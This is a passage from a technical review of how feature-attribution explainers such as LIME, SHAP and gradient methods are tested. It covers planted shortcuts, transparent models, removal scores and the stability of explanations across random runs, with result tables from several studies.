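The inserted shortcut is chosen at random, so the labels of the altered texts are unrelated to their other words, which is the r = 0.5 case for those texts. The original texts keep their labels, so the network must also learn the real task. The networks trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the shortcut test sets, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because, unlike human annotations, it establishes what the model relies on.

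Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest, a single made-up word determined the label. In the second, this word counted only if another made-up word was also present. In the third, the order of two made-up words determined the label. The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word.

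The gradient methods use the slopes of the output with respect to the numbers that represent a word. "Gradient length" is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. "Gradient × input" multiplies each slope by the corresponding number and adds up the results. Integrated gradients does the same with slopes averaged along a path from a blank text to the real one. The table gives each method's precision, averaged over the three datasets. Precision is the share of planted words that the method put at the top of its ranking.

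| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

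LIME found a single dominant word almost every time on both BERT and the LSTM. No gradient method did well on both networks, and the best one for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. A good result on one network therefore doesn't show that a method works on another.

LIME was much less reliable when two words determined the output together. A precision of 0.75 can mean that it found both words in half of the texts and only one in the other half. Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted words. For BERT on full film reviews with the word-in-context shortcut, LIME's precision was 0.77, but the average depth was 97 places. At that precision, LIME can have missed a word in at most 46% of the reviews, so the average depth in those reviews was more than 200 places. The reviews have about 200 words, so the missed word was often near the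 bottom, probably because LIME had given it a negative coefficient and the ranking puts words that favour the output first. For gradient length, the average depth was 2, which is the best possible.

LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For the single word in toxic comments, on BERT, it was 0.67 with 100 altered copies and 0.98 with 1,000. For the word-in-context shortcut in short reviews, it was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with BERT's unknown-word symbol, 0.63 when it deleted them, and 0.62 when it replaced them with BERT's mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask symbol did worse because it does not appear when BERT is trained on the new task. They trained each network only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

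### The dispute over earlier tests

Two earlier image tests planted features without changing the labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all birds on a sky background and all dogs on a bamboo forest. Their network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. They concluded that a correct explanation would give all the attribution to the background, and compared the explanations with a mask that marked only the background.

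Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. Here r was 1, so the 97% accuracy shows that the network can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal. Cutting out the animal also leaves a hole in the shape of a dog or a bird, so a map that highlights only the background may reflect a network that uses the animal's outline. For both reasons, the mask cannot serve as the correct answer.

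This makes LIME's scores in that test hard to use. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, LIME scored 0.59 against the mask and 0.88 against a second mask. Adebayo and colleagues made the second mask by weighting the first with LIME's own attributions for the background alone, so the higher score partly measures how similar LIME's output is to other LIME output. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) later built a debugging check on the same set-up, and that check may have the same weakness.

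In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared a feature's importance between networks, without claiming to know its exact importance in any of them. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An explanation should give the object more attribution in the first network than in the second. They also trained a series of scene networks, varying how many kinds of scene had a dog pasted into every image. The dog is most informative when it appears in only one kind of scene and useless when it appears in all of them.

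Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always recognise the scene from the scenery, even when the dog is informative. Yang and Kim had checked this by removing the dog. Accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78% for a network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests, but only from 95% to 93% for one trained with dogs in every scene. Zhou and colleagues reply that the first network had never been trained on a bamboo forest without a dog, so the larger fall may only show that it handles unfamiliar images badly.

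This objection affects the series of scene networks much more than the comparison of object and scene networks. In that comparison, every object appears in every scene, so the objects can't be used to predict the scene label, and removing them raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%. The comparison's results are still useful for finding false positives. Yang and Kim did not test LIME, but they found that guided backpropagation, a gradient method, gave similar attributions whether or not the object mattered to the network.

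### What a pass shows

An explainer can pass a planted-feature test for the wrong reason. Some methods highlight sharp edges and high contrast regardless of how the network uses them, and a watermark has both. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this on pictures of cats and dogs. The watermark stood out in the maps of all five methods, even when the network had been trained without watermarks or with watermarks that were equally common in both classes.

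In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to images of one class and trained networks that relied on it, meaning that adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For comparison networks, the figure was below 10%. They then scored how closely the explanations of tagged images matched a mask that highlights only the tag. For dog breeds, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on the network that relied on the tag, which would have looked like a pass on its own, but it also scored 0.77 on the network that didn't. For bone age on X-rays, the scores were 0.67 and 0.46.

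A planted-feature test therefore needs a second network for which the feature is not useful, and a method should pass only if its explanations of the two networks clearly differ. LIME may do better than the gradient methods, given Garreau and von Luxburg's guarantee about unused features in tabular data. But neither the 2022 tests nor *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) included LIME. Yang and colleagues planted triggers of varying visibility, replaced the pixels an explanation ranked highest with those of the clean image, and checked whether the network returned to its original answer. They left out LIME and SHAP because they considered such methods unreliable and slow.

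Even an explainer that genuinely passes a planted-feature test may fail on natural features. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but they don't claim that passing an easy test guarantees anything about real images. Planting a made-up word that always determines the label is about the easiest test possible. The 2022 tests included a blurred background as well as the tag, and the gradient methods struggled to reveal the blur even though the networks relied on it.

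Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a more natural shortcut on the language model GPT-2. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These names appeared in just 0.3% of the training data. Inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, so the name had a strong effect, but the other words still mattered. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite sentiment.

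Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether the attributions could separate the "bad" actor's name from random names. LIME, with 3,000 copies, ranked the two groups about as well as a new method that uses the model's attention weights, and better than integrated gradients. So LIME can find a dominant word that is less artificial than a made-up symbol. But the new method left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the answer.

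*MetaBackdoor* (2026) gives a case where the planted feature is the length of the text. Integrated gradients concentrated on the trigger word when a word controlled a language model's output, but spread over the words around and after the length limit when length controlled it. The paper treats attributions only as correlational evidence and uses controlled changes to the input to find the cause.

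The evidence on LIME in these tests is also getting old. Zhou et al. and Bastings et al. published their results in 2021, using networks that date from before 2020 (ResNet-34, LSTMs, BERT and GPT-2). The scores apply only to the networks tested, although the bound on accuracy holds for any network. Before explaining the real model, Zhou et al. recommend a dry run, which involves training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it. The dry run should use the same architecture, number of copies, kernel width and replacement for missing features as the real explanation. It should also include a faint mark, an obvious mark and inputs without the mark.

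This kind of test shows only whether the explainer finds a dominant feature. The accuracy bound can't establish that a network uses a minor feature that never changes the predicted class, and when labels are assigned at random, an accurate network gains little from any feature other than the mark. To check the attributions of minor features, we need models in which we know how much each feature contributes.

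## Testing the explainer on models whose workings are known

A person can read a decision tree or a small logistic regression to see which features it uses, then compare an explanation with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in their 2016 paper. They trained both kinds of model to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. For each explanation, LIME used 15,000 altered copies of the review and listed up to ten words. On average, the list contained over 90% of the words the model used, for both models and both datasets.

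A competing method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect a word's influence even when another word would produce the same output in its absence.

The 90% figure is a recall, so it doesn't measure how many of the words LIME listed were unused by the model. It also weights every used word equally, so it doesn't show whether the words LIME missed were dominant or minor. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat the test with models that used hundreds of words, so we can't tell whether the task was easier because the models used so few.

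### A network that reads only selected words

Camburu and colleagues ran a similar test on neural networks trained on real text. The first part of each network selects words from a beer review, and the second part predicts a rating from those words alone. They used separate networks for appearance, aroma and palate, which selected about 17, 11 and 9 words per review, respectively.

Words that the network does not select can still affect its output by influencing which words it selects. Suppose the first part of a network passes only "very" to the second part when it reads "very good", only "not" when it reads "not good", and "good" when the word stands alone. The second part could then return 1 for "very" and 0.1 for "not". "Good" affects the outputs for both phrases, even though the second part does not receive it in either case.

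To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the network as if they were a complete review. If the network selected all of them again, its output was the same, and the researchers kept the review. In the example, the network would select nothing from "very" alone, so they would drop the review. This check removed 16% of the reviews for appearance, 72% for aroma and 39% for palate. Some of the removed reviews were probably harmless, since a review failed even if the network left out only the word "the" the second time.

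They then kept only reviews in which at least one selected word met their 0.1 threshold for clear relevance, and usually just one or two did. After both steps, 12% to 23% of the original reviews remained, depending on the aspect. The test therefore covers reviews in which a few words dominate.

An explainer makes an error if it ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The worst error is to put an unselected word first.

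| Aspect | LIME: unused word first | SHAP: unused word first | LIME: any misranking | SHAP: any misranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4.24% | 4.74% | 24.39% | 16.81% |
| Aroma | 14.79% | 4.24% | 32.08% | 13.53% |
| Palate | 2.92% | 2.65% | 13.93% | 9.20% |

In 85% to 97% of the reviews, LIME's top word was one the network had selected. But LIME's errors were often large. For aroma, LIME ranked an average of 12.7 unused words above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word, compared with 0.8 for SHAP. Only a third of the reviews had any misranking, and those averaged about 40 such words. A list of LIME's top ten words would often have left out a clearly relevant word.

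In one palate review, "gorgeous" was the only clearly relevant word. LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, though the network had selected neither. This error would be hard to notice because most people would accept "mouthfeel" as a reason for a palate rating.

The error rates in the table are somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, because some of the errors may be correct additive attributions. The test checks whether an explanation identifies the words the network used for this output, which is what a selective explanation should do, but LIME and SHAP give additive explanations. If LIME deletes "gorgeous", the network may select "mouthfeel" instead, and its output then depends on "mouthfeel". An average over altered copies should therefore give "mouthfeel" some attribution, just as it should for "good" in the film review. The check for hidden influence doesn't rule this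 out, because it leaves all the selected words in place.

Camburu and colleagues also tested L2X, a selective method that learns to pick a small set of informative words. It still put an unused word first in 6.6%, 13.0% and 12.8% of the reviews. L2X requires the number of words to be set in advance. The researchers chose 23, 18 and 13, based on human annotations, although only one or two words usually had a clear effect.

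LIME's poor result on aroma may also stem from its default of merging all occurrences of a word into one feature. The network can select a word in one place and not in another, but LIME then gives both occurrences the same score.

### Contributions that add up

The beer test shows which words a network did not use, but not how much each of the other words contributed. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested the sizes of attributions on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Each formula is a sum of separate terms, so each term's value is its true contribution to the output. The formulas had 2 to 1,024 features, with up to 95% of them unused.

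In some terms, features interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. In x₄/x₁, for example, a change in x₄ matters more when x₁ is small. There is no single correct way to divide this term between x₁ and x₄, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the two features' attributions and compare the sum with the true total of the terms that contain them. This comparison is lenient because an explanation can divide the sum badly without lowering its score.

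The test covered five explainers, including LIME and SHAP. The errors of all five grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. Many formulas contain logarithms or square roots, and an altered copy of the input can fall where these have no real value. This failure should not occur with an ordinary neural network, which returns an output for any numbers. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features grew, but only because it had failed on the more complicated of the large formulas.

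Carmichael and Scheirer also trained two kinds of additive model on real data. One adds up smooth curves, each depending on one feature or a small group of features, and the other adds up small neural networks in the same way. The table shows the cosine distance between the true contributions and those given by the explanation. The distance is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

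| Data | Curves: LIME | Curves: SHAP | Networks: LIME | Networks: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

On small images of handwritten digits, where the network contained many interactions, the distance was 0.253 for LIME and 0.049 for SHAP.

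Part of SHAP's lead comes from the scoring. SHAP measures each contribution relative to an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the average true contribution back before comparing. LIME's estimate, calculated from its coefficient and the feature's value, has to match the whole contribution. Still, LIME's errors could have badly misled someone checking the house-price network for racial bias. The network used a column calculated from the share of Black residents in each town. LIME roughly matched the column's average contribution but missed how it varied between towns. Its typical error was 3.0 times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 0.13 times for SHAP.

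Carmichael and Scheirer's stated findings concern the number of features and interactions, so they don't show whether explanations were more accurate when a few features dominated. Cosine distance is also a poor measure of this because it depends mostly on the largest contributions. If the true contributions are 10, 1 and 1 and an explanation gives 10, −1 and −1, the distance is only 0.04. LIME could therefore have given minor features the wrong sign on the COMPAS network, where its distance was 0.062.

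### When a feature's effect has no fixed sign

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) show how an interaction can change even the direction of an attribution. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival.

They started from the average prediction and fixed the boy's features one at a time. Fixing his sex first lowered the prediction by 19 percentage points. Fixing his class next lowered it by another 7 points, and fixing his age then raised it by 81. When they fixed his age before his class instead, age added 27 points and class added 48. A single number for class can't show that travelling in second class lowered the prediction when his age was unknown but raised it sharply once his age was known.

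SHAP, which averages over the orders, gave +0.41 for age, −0.09 for sex and +0.24 for class. LIME gave −0.16, +0.41 and −0.03. All three signs are reversed, and LIME's values would mean that being male raised the boy's chance of survival. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may have caused the disagreement, but confusing the probability of survival with the probability of death would also reverse the signs, so this is weak evidence about LIME. The change in the effect of class is better evidence because it doesn't depend on LIME.

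Gosiewska and Biecek's own method, iBreakDown, reports a strong interaction as one item. For the boy, age and class together added 54 points. They applied it to 5,600 predictions by tree-based models on 28 datasets. They report in the text that about 71% of the explanations contained an interaction, but the counts in their tables add up to 36%. The rate was 51% for random forests and 15% for models made of trees that each use a single feature, which they treat as free of interactions. They attribute that 15% to correlated features. The logistic function may also contribute, since it can create interactions in a probability even if the underlying score has none. Users of iBreakDown can therefore expect it to report some interactions that the model's structure doesn't contain.

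### Transparent models for tables

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, compared explanations with 35 transparent models trained on 14 tabular datasets. For a decision tree, they counted a feature as important if the tree tested it on the path to its prediction for that input. For a regression, they kept only features whose coefficients were within 5% of the range from the largest one. They averaged five runs of LIME and SHAP, then shortened the resulting feature lists by the same 5% rule.

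Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Model | LIME precision | LIME recall | SHAP precision | SHAP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Linear and logistic regressions | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

For the trees, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were nearly always ones the tree had used, but the lists left out most of the other features it used. The comparison method causes some of these omissions. If a tree tests seven features and one of them gets by far the largest attribution, the 5% rule cuts the explanation to that feature alone, which gives a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.14.

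LIME did best on regressions with mostly categorical columns. It had perfect precision and recall on three such linear regressions. Its precision fell below 0.5 on only two linear regressions. Both used only numerical columns, where the choice of bins can distort the coefficients.

Even when anyone can read a model, the "true" contributions of its features depend on how importance is defined. This mostly explains SHAP's low scores on regressions. Velmurugan and colleagues ranked features by the size of their coefficients, but SHAP correctly gives zero to a feature whose value is average, even if its coefficient is large.

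The results for naive Bayes have a similar problem. This classifier looks up how likely each feature's value is in each class and multiplies these likelihoods. A feature's effect therefore depends on the ratio between its two likelihoods, but Velmurugan and colleagues measured its importance by the difference. Likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.01 favour one class by 50 to 1, while 5 and 4 favour it by only 1.25 to 1, although the second difference is about twice as large. LIME's low score may partly reflect this choice, though SHAP did much better by the same measure.

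Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, avoid this difficulty by explaining the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. For both logistic regression and naive Bayes, the log odds are exactly a constant plus one term per feature. They used 20 datasets and measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the explanation puts the features in the right order of importance and averages 0 if the order is random.

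LIME's average was 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.55 for naive Bayes, and SHAP's was 0.40 for both. A simpler method, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in output, reached 0.55 and 0.63. LIME's results ranged across datasets from 0.05 to 0.81 for logistic regression and from −0.26 to 0.91 for naive Bayes.

The scores also varied with the scaling of the columns. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues scaled every numerical column to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardizing it, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The researchers suggest that explainers make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. The measure of truth may also be responsible, because it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value and so depends on where zero lies. A column at its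 minimum contributes nothing on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can contribute a lot on a standardized scale, where zero is the average.

Rank correlation is an especially strict test when one feature dominates. Suppose an explanation correctly ranks the dominant feature first and orders the others at random. With n features, the expected rank correlation is 3/(n + 1), or 0.14 for 20 features. The explanation would satisfy someone who wants only the main reason for an output, but it would appear to fail this test.

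Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues recognize that having many unimportant features can lower the measure. They argue that this didn't happen in their datasets, since at least one method usually scored above 0.4. They don't report how concentrated the contributions were, so readers can't tell from their results whether concentration helped. LIME came first by cosine and Euclidean similarity, which depend more on the large contributions, but the simpler method came first by rank correlation.

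### Networks with weights set by hand

Training makes it hard to know which features a network uses. For *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre, so the researchers instead built networks by setting every weight themselves.

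Their main network has 17 layers. It counts the pixels of several target colours and returns the colour with the most. Every pixel in these colours affects the output equally, so the test shows how an explainer performs when contributions are spread out rather than when one feature dominates.

An explainer passes if its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.5. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with Felzenszwalb. With Quickshift it passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6, and with SAM, a neural network for segmentation, it passed at both thresholds. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution, so it must be wrong about some pixels in any patch that covers both a coloured shape and the background. Similarly, if a dominant feature such as a small watermark filled only part of its patch, LIME could rank the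 right patch first and still highlight mostly irrelevant pixels.

The results also depended on what replaced the missing pixels. Occlusion covers parts of an image and records the change in output. It failed when it covered them with black but passed when it used the true background colour, a grey so dark that few people could tell it from black.

In one version of the network, Zhang and colleagues made unfamiliar colours produce unpredictable outputs, as they might in a trained network. They then ranked explainers with a common test that inserts pixels in order of attribution and tracks the output. The rank correlation between this ranking and the true one was 0.42 without the unpredictable outputs and 0.02 with them. LIME also relies on the outputs for altered images, so it may have similar trouble with trained networks if grey patches make their outputs unpredictable.

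### From simple models to ordinary networks

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that ordinary networks contain more interactions, among more features, than their test models do, so an explainer that does badly on the test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks. Velmurugan and colleagues caution that success on a simple model doesn't imply success on a complicated one. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat their test as a way to reject explainers, not to approve them.

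The warning about success is sound, but the argument from failure has exceptions. LIME was far more accurate on Carmichael and Scheirer's sums of neural networks than on their sums of curves, even though both used the same groups of features. A failure on a simple model is evidence about an ordinary network only if its cause is also present there. Coarse patches and badly placed bins also affect networks because they come from LIME's own procedure, and so do interactions, which are abundant in networks. Formulas without a real value are not a problem for networks.

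The beer-review network is the closest to an ordinary one because it was trained on real text. But an ordinary network uses every word as input, and nobody can list the words it ignores. The error rates also apply only to the minority of reviews with a clearly relevant word, so they suggest that LIME usually finds a dominant word but don't show how it would do on the other reviews.

None of these studies changed only how concentrated the contributions were, so they can't establish that a dominant feature makes a model easier to explain. Anyone with a table of data can test this by writing a formula from its columns, with a slope of 8 for one standardized column and 1 for several others, and explaining the formula with the LIME settings they plan to use on the network. They would record the errors in sign and size separately for the steep column and the shallow ones, then lower the steep slope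 to 1 and repeat. Adding a product of two columns to the formula would show how much an interaction changes the result.

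## Checking an explanation on the network in use

We don't know the true contributions of the features in an ordinary network, so we can't check an explanation against them. We can still change the input and see how the output responds, run the explainer again to see if it gives the same explanation, and compare that explanation with those from other explainers. Changing the input should come first because it tests the explanation against the network, while the other checks only compare explanations with one another.

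### Removing and keeping the top features

Let f(x) be the network's output for the class it predicted, and let r be the features at the top of the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for explanations of text classifiers, define two scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good list has high comprehensiveness, because removing its features lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features barely changes the output. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so readers should check the definition before comparing numbers.

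The logistic network from the section on fit scores outputs the logistic function of 8z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 4, which is 0.998 when all three features are present. Without z₁ the output is 0.119, and with z₁ alone it is 0.982. A list containing only z₁ therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.878 and a sufficiency of 0.016. A list of z₂ and z₃ has a comprehensiveness of 0.016 and a sufficiency of 0.878.

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | What to suspect |
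|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The list includes the features that determined the output, perhaps along with some that did not |
| Low | Low | Other features back up the listed ones, or the network gives this output even to a blank input |
| High | High | The listed features work only together with others that the list omits |
| Low | High | The list misses the features that matter |

Two extra measurements make the scores easier to judge. One is the output for a blank input. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, point out that many models have a catch-all class for anything that fits nowhere else. Damaging an input from that class leaves it in the class, so removal reveals little. The other measurement is the score of random lists of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues made this comparison for networks based on BERT,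 removing or keeping between 1% and 50% of the words and averaging the results:

| Task | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims against a source | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
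| Relation between two sentences | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beat the random lists on both scores in all five tasks. For the sentence pairs, however, removing the words LIME picked changed the output a lot, but keeping only those words worked little better than keeping random ones, probably because the network has to compare the two sentences. In the film reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the words that people had marked, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, which is another case where the more plausible explanation was not the more faithful one.

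The scores also depend on the length of the list. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that scores are not comparable across datasets with different list lengths. Reporting scores separately for several lengths is safer.

### Features that back each other up

Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two words is present, and the text contains both. Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so that word's comprehensiveness is 0, which makes it look useless. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is the best possible score. Zhou and colleagues note that removing the words one after the other does not solve the problem, because whichever word is removed first gets no credit.

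The remedy is to remove the words together and compare the result with the separate removals:

backup = fall without both − fall without the first − fall without the second

Here the backup is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For "nice" and "good" in the first film review, it is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.6. A negative value means each word needs the other. For example, if the network outputs 1 only when both words are present, the backup is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

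Ten candidate features make 45 pairs, which is usually few enough to remove each pair in turn. Removing pairs misses cases where three or more features back each other up. When comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both low, larger groups therefore need to be removed too, as in Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets.

In a long text, many different words can support the same classification. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT network that classifies film reviews, taking the top tenth of the words as the explanation. The network's confidence fell by only 0.01 when it was given LIME's words alone. It fell by 0.38 when those words were removed, so the other nine tenths of the review still supported the same classification fairly well. Keeping only a random tenth of the words lowered confidence by 0.06,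 less than keeping the words chosen by attention weights (0.11) or integrated gradients (0.08). Sufficiency, which tests whether the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, is therefore a weak test for texts like these, because almost any sample of the words will pass.

Some researchers retrain the network after removing features, so that it adapts to incomplete inputs. Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained network may reach the same accuracy by using a different feature, which would make the original feature look unimportant. Hsia and colleagues add that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained.

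### Testing minor features with the dominant one held fixed

A dominant feature can determine both comprehensiveness and sufficiency almost alone. Suppose the logistic network has a fourth feature, z₄, that has no effect on its output. A list of z₁ and z₂ has a comprehensiveness of 0.950 and a sufficiency of 0.004. A list of z₁ and z₄ scores 0.878 and 0.016, which most people would also accept, although the list wrongly includes z₄.

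Averaging over several list lengths does not help. If the dominant word is in the top 1% and removing it causes nearly the whole fall, removing any longer list causes about the same fall, whatever order the other words are in.

Correlations have the same weakness. A common metric correlates the attributions with the effects of removing features one at a time. Removing z₁, z₂ and z₄ lowers the network's score, measured before the logistic function, by 8, 1 and 0 respectively. An explanation that attributes 8, 0 and 1 to them ranks the two minor features in the wrong order, but its correlation with the true effects is still 0.97.

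We can test the minor features by keeping z₁ in every altered copy and leaving it out of the correlation. Removing z₂ then lowers the score before the logistic function from 6 to 5, while removing z₄ doesn't change it. This test also catches wrong signs. If an explanation gives z₂ a negative attribution, removing z₂ should raise the output, but here it lowers it.

Repeating the test without the dominant feature z₁ shows how the network uses z₂ when z₁ is missing, but the version that keeps z₁ matters more for explaining the actual input. If there are too many minor features to test individually, we can rank them, remove the top and bottom halves separately, and check that removing the top half has the larger effect.

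### Repeating the fit with new random samples

LIME should run at least ten or twenty times on the same input with different random seeds. Fixing the seed makes the runs identical but only hides the variation.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 20 times on each of several inputs, with 1,000 altered copies per run. (This is not the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.) To measure the overlap between two lists of features, they divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. One model was a random forest that classifies tumours from 30 features. The other was a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which gives LIME 600 features.

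| Features compared | Random forest | Neural network, patient 1 | Neural network, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the random forest, LIME always found the same two leading features but sometimes swapped their order. The third feature was stable, but the fourth and fifth varied. For the neural network, even the top feature was unreliable. For the first patient, two runs gave the same top feature only 37% of the time, and a doctor who ran LIME once would not have seen this variation.

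Variation can thus affect the top of the list as well as the bottom, depending on how large the gap between features ranked next to each other is compared with the sampling noise. Zhou, Hooker and Wang also explained a formula with five features whose slopes at the input were about 18, 11, 11, 5.2 and 5. The steepest feature came first in every run, and the top three were always the same. The overlap fell to 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four, where the cutoff fell between features with nearly equal slopes. A clearly dominant feature should therefore be stable. If it isn't, either it is not dominant in this neighbourhood or the number of copies is far too small.

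S-LIME adds features one at a time and tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it increases the number of copies from n to n(Z_α / Z_p)², where Z_p is the observed lead in standard errors and Z_α is the lead required. For example, if the observed lead is 1 and the required lead is 1.645, S-LIME uses 2.7 times as many copies. With up to 100,000 copies, the top feature for both sepsis patients was the same in every run, and every other overlap was at least 0.78. No number of copies can separate two features that are exactly tied, so the method needs an upper limit on copies, and the explanation should present such features as tied.

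BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) present in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, puts an interval around each attribution. It treats the surrogate's errors as random noise and estimates from a small first sample how many more copies the user needs:

additional copies = 4s² / (π̄ · (W / 1.96)²) − S

S is the number of copies in the first sample, s² is their weighted mean squared error, and π̄ is their average weight. The constant 1.96 gives a 95% interval. In the formula, W is the distance from the attribution to either end of the interval, although the paper calls it the interval's width. If s² is 0.01, π̄ is 0.5 and W is 0.02, a total of about 770 copies is enough.

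An attribution a tenth the size of the dominant one needs about 100 times as many copies before its interval excludes zero and its sign is clear. The signs of minor features can therefore be little better than guesses even when the top feature is reliable.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two summary numbers from 0 to 100. The variables index is the average share of listed features that two runs have in common. The coefficients index is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95% intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over the features. Two lists of five with four features in common score 80 on the variables index but 0.67 on the overlap measure in the table above, so the two scales are not interchangeable. The coefficients index can be high even when the fits are very noisy, because noisy fits have wide intervals that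 overlap easily. Neither index shows where in the list the variation lies, so it is worth computing the overlap separately for the top feature, the top two and so on.

Using more copies, within practical limits, does not always help. Tan and colleagues found an overlap below 0.4 on one photograph with the narrow kernel discussed earlier, even with 16,384 copies per run.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

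Agreement between runs shows that the sampling noise is small. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of perturbed copies of the input grows, the uncertainty about the attributions shrinks to zero, but the surrogate's error in fitting the network remains. Visani and colleagues also caution that a stable explanation may still describe the model poorly.

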